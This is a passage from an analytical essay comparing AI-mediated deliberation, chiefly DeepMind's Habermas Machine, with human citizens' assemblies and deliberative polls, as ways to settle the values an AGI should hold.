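S1 has the higher sum, while S2 has the higher product and the higher minimum score. The choice switches from S1 to S2 when α rises past about 0.8. Setting α is a value judgment about how much of the majority's satisfaction the group should give up to spare one member a rule she cannot bear, so facts about the five people can't settle whether it should be 0.5 or 2. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls could therefore agree on every score in the table and still choose different statements.

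The Habermas Machine has no α, but it still isn't neutral. Four of the five members prefer S1 to S2, so the Schulze method picks S1 by four votes to one. The fifth member's vote would count the same if she had given S1 a 4 instead of a 1. Tessler and colleagues defend rankings by arguing that adding up scores requires the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's. Scores also reward exaggeration. If the machine judged each statement by its lowest score, any member could block a statement by exaggerating a mild dislike. These are good reasons to distrust scores, but rankings leave out the fact that S1 is a disaster for one member. The critique round recovers some of this information, because the fifth member can write about her brother and the machine can use what she writes in its revision.

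In practice the rule may matter less often than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues had the same system choose drafts by the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian functions, and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. The utilitarian picks even did better than the Rawlsian picks on the Rawlsian measure. Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because drafts with a high average also tended to please the strongest dissenter, so conflicts like the one between S1 and S2 were rare. Their participants were people in the United Kingdom discussing matters such as speed limits and food taxes, and on about half of the questions in the main evaluation, no two members of the group started on opposite sides. Groups that disagree about whether a machine may keep a man alive against his will could face such conflicts more often.

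Someone therefore has to choose the rule before people deliberate. Palomo Hernández studies the Habermas Machine's design as a choice of norms and values that affects deliberation. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in making the rule explicit, because designers could adjust it to amplify minority voices and anyone could inspect the change. A language model told only to write a fair compromise also makes trade-offs between people, but nobody can see what they are. Still, developers who pick the rule for a discussion about an AGI's values decide in advance how much one person's strong objection counts. The participants could vote on the rule instead, but they would need another rule to count those votes.

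### From five people to 1,000

The experiments used small groups, but an AGI's values concern far more people. Language models can now process the opinions of a larger group. At 65 words each, 1,000 opinions come to 65,000 words, and Tessler and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could process them all at once. But a resident who wanted to check the final statement against those opinions would have to read as much text as a short novel.

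Hierarchical aggregation would combine the 1,000 opinions in stages, first at tables of ten and then in clusters of ten tables. Its main attraction is that residents could check the results more easily. The machine would run 111 times, once for each table, once for each cluster and once at the end, with only ten inputs per run. A resident could compare her table's statement with the ten opinions behind it, her cluster's statement with ten table statements, and the final text with ten cluster statements. If the statements are as long as those in the 2024 experiments, about 126 words, she would read roughly 3,200 words to trace her opinion to the final text. If it disappeared along the way, she could find the stage where that happened.

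Tessler and colleagues cite as a precedent a 2021 project that used GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries. The comparison is useful but limited, because a reader can check a summary against the book, while no original text records what 1,000 people agree on. The closest thing to a test is to show them the final statement and count how many accept it.

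The final statement can lack majority support even if every stage passes inspection. If the upper stages treat each table as one voter, a table that split six to four counts as much as a unanimous one. If the statement at every stage simply followed the majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. This is a worst case, because the machine is designed to write compromises, but a resident who checked only her own branch would not notice the problem. Organisers could guard against it by having all 1,000 residents rank the last few candidate statements.

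Tessler and colleagues also worry that a machine that seeks the approval of a very large group might produce short, bland statements. Suppose that one person in twenty objects to the one-day delay. A group of five drawn at random has about a 77% chance of containing no objector, so a statement that includes the delay can often win everyone's support. Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 objectors. To win their approval too, a mediator has to soften the text, perhaps to "an AGI should respect patients and protect them from harm". Almost everyone could sign this, including the people who want the AGI to cancel the prescriptions and those who want it to refuse. For choosing an AGI's values, a specific statement that 80% accept may be better than a vague one that 99% accept, but a machine trained only to win endorsement would produce the vague one.

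### Compromise as a point between texts

The Habermas Machine writes drafts first and then predicts who would like them. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon start by calculating where a compromise should lie on a map of possible texts. A sentence encoder, a program that converts a text into 512 numbers, gives each text its coordinates on this map. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they are close together. Each person has an ideal text, and the method assumes that people prefer texts closer to their ideal.

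Everyone starts as a coalition of one. The mediator picks two coalitions and finds the average of their positions, weighted by size. A language model then writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts, and the mediator proposes the one closest to the average. In the simplest version, members accept the proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo, the rule that applies if nothing changes. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process repeats until one coalition contains a majority. Organisers could require a larger share, up to full consensus.

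Suppose opinions lie on a scale from 0, an AGI that always obeys the heart patient, to 10, one that always overrides him. If a coalition of three people favors 3 and a single person favors 7, the mediator would propose the average, (3 × 3 + 7) / 4 = 4. If the status quo is 0, all four accept, because 4 is closer to each of their ideals than 0 is.

Briman and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, in which language models wrote sentences about global warming on behalf of up to 1,000 imaginary people. The mediator needed about five rounds to form a majority when it chose the best of ten sentences, 7.5 when it wrote a single sentence per round, and about 42 when the sentences were random. Most of the reduction in rounds therefore came from writing a sentence that combined the two texts, and less came from selecting the best of ten. In the Habermas Machine's ablations, by contrast,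 the selection step contributed most. The simulated people judged proposals in ways the designers had specified, so the results show that the procedure can finish quickly, but not whether real people would accept the compromises.

The map could also mislead the mediator. An encoder might place "an AGI may override a patient" and "an AGI may not override a patient" close together because they share nearly all their words, even though their supporters disagree strongly. Briman and colleagues concede that distance on the map may not match people's preferences on every subject.

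The outcome also depends on the status quo. If it were 3.5 instead of 0, the three people at 3 would refuse the same proposal, because they would already have something closer to what they want. A town revising its parking rules knows what happens if the talks fail, but people choosing values for a new AGI may have no agreed status quo. Whoever named one would influence which compromises the group accepted.

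## Do groups agree more with an AI mediator than with a human one?

In Google DeepMind's experiments, people somewhat preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those by human mediators. There is much less evidence that the machine brought them closer to agreement on the issue itself.

Researchers who test AI moderation measure three different outcomes: whether people approve of a text, whether their opinions change, and how well they talk to one another. None of these amounts to a lasting consensus on values, especially when measured minutes after the discussion ends.

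### The human mediators were amateurs

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, using 439 of the study's 5,734 UK participants. They picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators got some training in how to write a group statement, and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, which could add about half to their base pay. The bonus gave them good reason to try hard, but Tessler and colleagues call them "nonprofessional", so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

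For each question, the other members wrote their opinions and then compared one statement from the machine with one from the human mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In a statistical model that allows for repeated answers from the same people, the machine's share was 57.5%, with a range of uncertainty from 53.5% to 61.4%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the margin is modest, since the human statements won 44% of the time even though amateurs wrote them in a few minutes.

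Members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated them as better written. Length may partly explain this, because the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. The difference in agreement remained after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the human statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. But their ratings of the two sets of statements did not differ reliably on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

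The comparison had no critique round, so it tested only first drafts, whereas a mediator would normally hear objections and revise. In the main experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether this was only because they had put work into the revision, Tessler and colleagues ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. The groups still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. The human mediators never had the same chance to revise, and they might have gained more from it than the machine did.

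Participants in the study knew that an algorithm had written the machine's statements, which may also have made them more willing to agree. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's reply to the study, in which they argue that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of its design. Someone who assumes that a computer is impartial may approve of a compromise that she would have criticised if a neighbour had written it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement, labelled sometimes as written by a human and sometimes as written by a machine.

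In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues summarise the result as AI mediation "outperforming human mediation". This is a fair description of how people rated the texts, but readers could easily take it to mean that the groups with an AI mediator agreed more with one another, which is a separate question.

### Did opinions move closer together?

Before and after each session, participants said how much they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a split of four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

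In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. The score rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to about one such move in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The measure doesn't include strength of opinion, so a group counts as unanimous even if one member strongly agrees and the rest only lean that way.

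Participants reported no change in their opinion in 60.3% of discussions and coming closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in two thirds of discussions they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have found a better wording for what they already thought.

To test whether mediation caused the rise in agreement, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement. Group agreement did not change, which suggests that seeing other people's views is not enough to increase it. But participants couldn't reply to each other as they would in an ordinary discussion, and the control also left out the critique round. The result therefore doesn't rule out that five people would have agreed more after talking for an hour without a mediator.

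In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged by a similar amount in discussions where the human mediator's statement won and in those where the AI's did. They suggest that the convergence may come from hearing each side privately and then proposing a text, whoever writes it. The LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine* likewise concludes that the machine was slightly better than human mediators at writing statements that people liked and about the same at increasing agreement.

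Even this is weak evidence that humans and the machine are equal. Every group in that experiment saw one statement of each kind, so we can't tell which one changed a member's opinion. The analysis also selects the discussions in which the human mediator did well. A better test would assign each group to either the machine or a professional mediator, let both revise their statements, and ask people for their opinions again some weeks later.

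Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, did assign people to separate conditions, although they studied bargaining. They had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, always an AI system, wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had a mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5, some had another online worker as mediator, and some had none. The disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator, and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance, with only 50 to 59 disputes in each condition.

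The AI mediator proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in, while human mediators had no reliable effect. A language model scored these emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear. So there is some evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down, but none that it got more of them to agree. The human mediators were again novices, and Hale and Gratch say that anyone who wants to use AI in serious professional disputes should first compare it with trained mediators.

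### A representative sample

Most of the people in the DeepMind experiments had signed up on a website that pays for online tasks. To test the machine on a more typical group, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies. They invited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Agreement within the groups rose, as it had in the other experiments.

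All of the groups discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence of this for five of the questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
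| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Tessler and colleagues connect these shifts with Habermas's idea that people who debate freely will tend to reach a common position. The prison result fits this idea because the majority grew. The asylum result fits less well. Before the discussions, 61% of participants did not support the change, and afterwards the sample was split almost evenly, so people had moved in the same direction but ended up further from a consensus. More discussion might have produced a large majority in favour, but three one-hour meetings are not enough to tell.

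The lack of movement on Brexit may matter more for the choice of an AGI's values, because some people will also come to that choice with fixed commitments. Tessler said at a public talk, reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected. When an audience member asked whether the machine helps people reason together or just refines the common ground they already have, he called the approach "minimally deliberative".

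### How much weight did the minority get?

A mediator can raise approval by writing down what the majority thinks and ignoring everyone else. Tessler and colleagues checked for this with a sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and calculated where each opinion and each group statement fell on it. From these positions, they estimated how much weight the majority's and the minority's opinions had in each statement.

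Suppose the majority's opinions average 10 on this line and the minority's average 0. A statement at 7.1 then gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The machine's initial statements gave the minority this weight, which matched its average share of the group (29%). After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the example statement to 6.4. It seems that the first draft weights each side by its size, the dissenters object, and the machine then gives them a bit more than their share.

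A person's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with their questionnaire rating. That is good for a measure based on a short paragraph, but it leaves plenty of room for error.

Giving minority views extra weight in the statements did not protect the minority from losing members. In the discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time, and opinions on average shifted toward the majority. This is possible because a statement can acknowledge a concern and still recommend the opposite. For example, "The AGI should obey the patient at once, though some of us fear that he will be alone when he regrets it" is half about the dissenters' fear but still recommends the majority's rule.

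### Automated moderators in live discussions

Other experiments put AI into live conversations between people, usually in the more modest role of chair. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a video platform that Stanford University developed for deliberative polls. It works best for groups of 8 to 15 people. The software manages the speakers, nudges people to talk and moves the group through its agenda, and no moderator, human or artificial, appears on the screen. The designers wanted participants to feel that the conversation was theirs.

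In Japan, a deliberative poll on this platform did about as well as an earlier in-person poll with human moderators on a very similar topic. There were early signs that women participated more equally than they had in person. But polls held at different times can differ in many ways besides moderation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software.

A trial in Finland avoided this problem by assigning people at random to three types of meeting. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund describe this Citizens' Parliament, where 671 people discussed two proposals on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. Some met face to face and some on Zoom, both with a human moderator, and the rest used an online platform with automated moderation. Everyone got the same briefing materials and could ask experts questions. In all three conditions, people learned about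 the issues, changed their opinions in the same direction and became less polarised. The amount of change differed slightly, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that the type of meeting did not affect the outcome overall.

This is the best evidence so far that software can take over a human moderator's routine work without making the results worse. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, quotes Herne as saying that the automated version is also considerably cheaper. However, the trial's failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. In an earlier abstract for the trial, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted that the three conditions would produce the same changes of opinion, and Fishkin devised the deliberative poll. The 671 participants also came from a random sample of 30,000 Finns, and may have been unusually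 willing to listen to others.

The Finnish participants became less polarised with or without automation, so this result does not support the stronger claim that AI helps people agree more than a human moderator can. The likely causes are the information, experts and structured small-group conversation that all three conditions shared. An organiser with a limited budget could still reasonably use automation, because it lets more people take part for the same money.

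### Better talk without more agreement

AI can also help people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a policy by text in 391 groups of three, without a mediator.

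Li and colleagues scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, a scale based on Habermas's ideas about good argument. Discussions earn points when participants justify their positions, show respect for people and for counterarguments, and try to build consensus. On average, groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect.

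The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the effect compared with the video was 0.38. Groups with no opposing views did no better with the chatbot. This is encouraging, since groups that already agree need less help.

The scoring calls for some caution because Li and colleagues used the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, to talk with participants and to grade their discussions. If participants picked up phrases or habits of argument from the chatbot, their discussions might have scored higher for that reason. The researchers compared the model's grades with those of a larger model, had humans check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. That makes the problem less likely, though human grading of all the discussions would be more convincing.

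People who talked with the chatbot did not change their minds more, but they tended to do so earlier. From start to finish, opinions moved an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary reflection and 0.79 with the video. About 30% of the people who talked with the chatbot changed their answer before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, who then changed more during the discussion.

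Opinions within each group did grow closer during the discussion. The gap between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to build a deeper consensus. The pattern fits this, but although each reduction was statistically significant, that doesn't establish that the three differ from one another. The experiment also had no human interviewer asking the same questions, so it can't show whether a person would have worked as well as the AI.

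AI suggestions during a chat have had similar results. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one of the two people in a divisive political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. That person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and argue for their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same.

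AI may also be able to change which arguments people hear. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) presents ArgumentBot, a language model that looks for arguments missing from an online discussion and adds them. The paper reports that the range of arguments grew even when participants knew the bot was an AI. Such a bot might remind a group of healthy people that patients would have to wait for the AGI's permission. This could improve the discussion but make agreement harder, because the group would have one more thing to disagree about.

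Supporters of deliberation needn't see this as a failure. Someone who understands an opponent's reasons and still rejects them has deliberated well. But better deliberation isn't enough for the AGI proposal, because developers still need a set of values at the end.

### Policy questions and moral questions

Nearly all of these experiments were about public policy. The Habermas Machine's users discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age and whether to privatise the National Health Service. In the representative sample, seven of the nine topics were policy questions, such as the retirement age, and the other two, national pride and the value of the internet, were mainly about what people care about. The Americans in the self-reflection experiment discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), federal funding for public broadcasting,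 and police use of live facial recognition.

Tessler and colleagues also screened their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the moral questions that people find hardest to agree on.

Policy questions do involve values. Whether the police should scan every face in a crowd depends partly on how much freedom people would give up for safety. But policies often contain a number that people can adjust. In a discussion that Li and colleagues quote, one participant thought the work requirement was too blunt and suggested 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering for people who are sick or injured. Participants who disagree about the principle can often agree on a number of hours. Some moral questions allow a similar compromise, such as letting the AGI delay the heart patient's order by one day. It is less clear what a mediator could offer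 a person who thinks a machine must never overrule him, even for a minute.

Policy disputes also depend more on facts than disputes about values do. The experiments measured only support for positions, so they can't distinguish participants who corrected a factual belief from those whose values changed.

In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues report on about 400 Finnish university students who deliberated about the use of AI in higher education in spring 2026. This topic is closer to AI's own conduct than those of the earlier experiments. Some groups used AI to learn about the topic, some to bring different viewpoints together, some for both and some for neither. Unlike the earlier experiments, this design can separate the effect of an AI informant from that of an AI mediator. But the topic is still a policy for one kind of institution,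 and students who disagree about AI in essays may agree on far more than people who disagree about whether a machine may keep a man alive against his will.

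## What does purely human deliberation offer that AI mediation does not?

People have deliberated in organised groups without AI for decades, and in Ireland this helped to change the constitution.

### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly, a body of residents chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Its most contested topic was the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which acknowledged the right to life of the unborn. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), the 99 members broadly matched the census in age, gender, social class and region. They spent five of their 12 weekends on the amendment. They questioned witnesses and talked in small groups with facilitators, whose job is to keep a discussion fair and on the subject.

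The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that the members heard from 40 experts in medicine, law and ethics, 17 lobby groups and six women affected by the amendment. In the votes that followed, 87.3% rejected the amendment, and 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason up to 12 weeks. The members agreed much more widely on removing the old rule than on what should replace it, but together the two votes gave politicians something specific to act on.

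In December 2017, a parliamentary committee that had considered the report recommended a referendum. In May 2018, about 19 months after the assembly began, voters removed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%, according to the Council of Europe. Most voters outside the assembly therefore accepted the change, but the assembly may not have been the reason, since Irish opinion may already have been moving that way.

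The assembly cost €2.05 million, according to a ministerial answer in *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025). If the cost was spread evenly over the 12 weekends, the five on abortion cost about €850,000. An earlier breakdown from the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2022) lists €1.51 million of spending. About half of this went on conference venues, catering, accommodation and travel, and 16% went on recruitment, facilitation and note-taking combined, so an AI system that replaced only the facilitators would have saved little. Moving the meetings online could have saved much more, but the members would have lost the meals and breaks they spent together.

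### A weekend in Dallas

It is hard to tell how much those weekends changed the Irish members' minds. The deliberative poll America in One Room measured such changes more clearly because it had a control group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared 523 registered voters who met in Dallas for four days in September 2019 with 844 who only answered the surveys. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and each group agreed on questions for experts with opposing views.

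Participants rated 47 policy proposals before and after the weekend. Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of these, with many people at the extremes. After the discussions, the two parties were closer on 22 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

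Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both ratings were still cool. The participants who began with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. Fishkin and colleagues explain the change by the contact hypothesis, the social psychology theory that prejudice falls when members of opposed groups meet as equals and work on a common task.

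The conversation itself seems to have helped change people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Similarly, in the DeepMind control experiment, people who read one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

Most of the changes in opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people again ten months later, in July 2020. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the participants' average score on immigration had fallen from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July it had risen again to 4.01. When the researchers compared the participants with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.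 The warmer feelings toward the other party had also faded considerably.

The effect on political engagement did last. In the follow-up, participants were more likely than the control group to say they were following the election campaign closely and that their political opinions were worth listening to. They also knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress, although nobody had taught them this in Dallas.

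Their voting intentions differed even more. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Some of this gap may have existed from the start, because the participants were slightly more liberal and better educated than the control group. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by predicting each person's vote from their earlier answers and background. Participants with moderate views still favoured Biden more than predicted.

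A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, so Fishkin and colleagues don't regard the fading of opinions as a failure. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to give the results to an AGI. Suppose developers had built a system to follow the participants' views on immigration as they stood on the Sunday afternoon. By the next summer, many participants would have disagreed with it. One could argue that the Sunday opinions should count for more because they were better informed, but someone would have to defend that choice to people who had since changed their minds. An AI mediator doesn't avoid this problem. The opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments could fade just as quickly, because people formed them in minutes.

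### Where human deliberation falls short

Drawing names by lot doesn't remove self-selection, because people can decline. The Irish members received no pay for their 12 weekends, only expenses and a contribution toward childcare. The chair then recommended recognizing members' time in some way, and each member of the next assembly, on gender equality, received a €500 voucher. In Dallas, the share of participants with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points lower than in the control group.

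Good discussions also depend on moderators. Without one, a confident speaker can take most of the time while others say nothing. The moderators in Dallas seem to have done well, since more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But with groups of 13, the 523 participants needed about 40 moderators, and a million people would need about 77,000, all of them able to hide their own views.

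Group pressure is another risk when people meet. The organisers in Dallas reduced it by avoiding any show of hands and collecting final opinions in confidential questionnaires. The Habermas Machine reduces it further because participants never meet. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them or link an opinion to its author.

| | Human deliberation | Habermas Machine |
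|---|---|---|
| Time | Four days in Dallas; five weekends on abortion in Ireland | About 15 minutes per question |
| Cost | €2.05 million for the whole Irish assembly | Mediation should be cheap, but organisers still have to recruit participants |
| Scale | 523 people in Dallas; 99 in Ireland | Groups of about five so far; the design for 1,000 people is untested |
| Equality of voice | Depends on how well facilitators restrain dominant speakers | Everyone gets the same time to write, but the model may misread people who express themselves less clearly |
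| Learning | Briefings, experts and other participants | Other people's views, as they appear in the group statements, but no experts or fact-checking |
| Trust between participants | Ratings of the other party rose by 13 to 14 points in Dallas, then faded | No data on how participants felt about one another |
| Acceptance by outsiders | 66.4% of Irish voters approved the change | No public decision to test it |

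These differences don't all come from the mediator. Five strangers who talked for 15 minutes without AI might not build much trust either, and an organiser could use the Habermas Machine in an assembly that lasted five weekends. A fair comparison would give both groups the same hours, experts and briefing materials. Human deliberation still has the stronger record on learning, trust and public acceptance, while the machine's main advantages are its speed and its potential to scale.

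### Is it deliberation if nobody meets?

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks the Habermas Machine leaves out an essential part of deliberation. In a Communications of the ACM blog post, *Computation and Deliberation: The Ghost in the Habermas Machine*, he imagines people in separate pods who develop policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that this isn't deliberation, because deliberation is a social process that involves trust, empathy and understanding. He thinks the friction the machine removes is valuable, because disagreements and emotional responses help people see what others care about.

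Suppose a man thinks an AGI should always cancel a patient's prescriptions at once, and a woman in his group has a brother who stopped taking his pills and died. In a meeting, she can tell him about her brother, and he can ask her what she thinks a day's delay would have changed. With the Habermas Machine, she writes a private critique, and he may later read a statement that mentions "concern for people in crisis" without ever learning why somebody in the group has that concern.

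Sætra also criticises the researchers for measuring whether participants agreed with the statements and with one another's positions, but not whether they came to respect people on the other side. A group could therefore score well even if the machine had only found wording that everyone could accept.

Relationships could help people reach an agreement and keep to it afterwards. Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another, and they leave open whether AI-mediated deliberation needs such trust. The evidence from Dallas partly supports Sætra. Meeting made people warmer toward their opponents, but much of that warmth had faded within ten months, so it might not have kept them to an agreement for long.

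Deliberation could also be worth doing because it gives people practice as citizens, whatever the group decides. Critics of automated deliberation compare it to sending a robot to the gym, where the robot lifts the weights but its owner doesn't get any stronger. The follow-up to America in One Room fits this comparison, since participants remained more engaged in politics after most of their new opinions had faded. If engagement is the most lasting benefit of deliberation, a machine that only produces a good statement may not provide it.

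Users of the Habermas Machine do get some practice at deliberating, since they have to give reasons, read a proposal and criticise it. Tessler and colleagues report that users often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and that most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. But these self-reports are much weaker evidence than a difference in political behaviour a year later.

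### The people outside the room

Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford, one of the machine's designers, accepts part of the objection. In The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), he says the machine is "never going to replace face-to-face deliberation". He says it can't recreate benefits such as empathy and mutual understanding, but he thinks it can offer scale.

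Tessler and colleagues add that only participants get the benefits of meeting, while a decision may bind far more people. They argue that a comparison of human and AI-mediated deliberation should include what people lose by being left out. In Ireland, 99 people got to know one another over 12 weekends, while everyone else could vote on a constitutional change they had not helped to develop. With an AGI, the people left out could number in the billions, and it would be odd to exclude nearly all of them so that a few hundred could have a better experience.

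This reply is persuasive only if the larger process gives people real influence. Someone who writes 65 words and ranks four statements has more say than someone who is left out, but perhaps not much more than someone who answers a survey. Organisers can also combine scale with conversation. In the Finnish trial, people who talked on an automated online platform learned and changed their opinions about as much as those who met in person with a human moderator. The relational objection is therefore a good reason to keep conversation between participants, but it gives little reason to insist on a human moderator.

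### People talk and AI helps

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used AI in this supporting role in March 2024, when deepfakes and fraudulent online advertisements were a growing concern. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received thousands of valid responses. It then selected 447 people who matched the population in characteristics such as gender, education and occupation. They met on Stanford University's online platform, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* by the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

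The participants sat at virtual tables of ten. Under the rule Tang describes, the AI only facilitated, and participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further. With the Habermas Machine, by contrast, a woman who wants to protect heart patients never has to convince anyone directly, because the machine looks for wording that the others will accept. The Taiwanese rule leaves persuasion to people, but it may also favour those who are good at it.

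The Japanese note *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* reports the ministry's survey results for two of the assembly's proposals. Agreement that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information fell from 88.5% before the discussions to 85.3% afterwards, and support for substantial fines on platforms that harm it by misusing AI fell from 89.9% to 85.5%. Most participants therefore already agreed with both proposals, and deliberation slightly reduced their agreement. The survey's two figures of about 85% are for these single proposals, although supporters of the assembly sometimes say that more than 85% of participants backed its final package of policies.

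A small fall does not mean the discussion was bad, since some participants may have found good reasons for doubt. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' summary, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, describes an extensive exchange about how to balance platform self-regulation with government oversight. But the assembly is better evidence that hundreds of people can deliberate online in a day than that AI support creates consensus.

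A British trial called Waves combined a large consultation with a small deliberation. The think tank Demos and its partners had €1 million for trials in South Staffordshire and the London borough of Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first stages in Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of these residents to reflect the borough's population, and this group discussed adult social care in three online sessions. Next, the organisers asked the wider public about the group's ideas, and planned to take the responses back to the group for a final round.

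This back-and-forth could address the problem of people outside the room. The 1,200 help set the agenda and can object to the results, while the 41 have time to understand the subject. A project on an AGI's values could do the same on a larger scale, but most participants would still miss the long conversations and have less influence than the smaller group.

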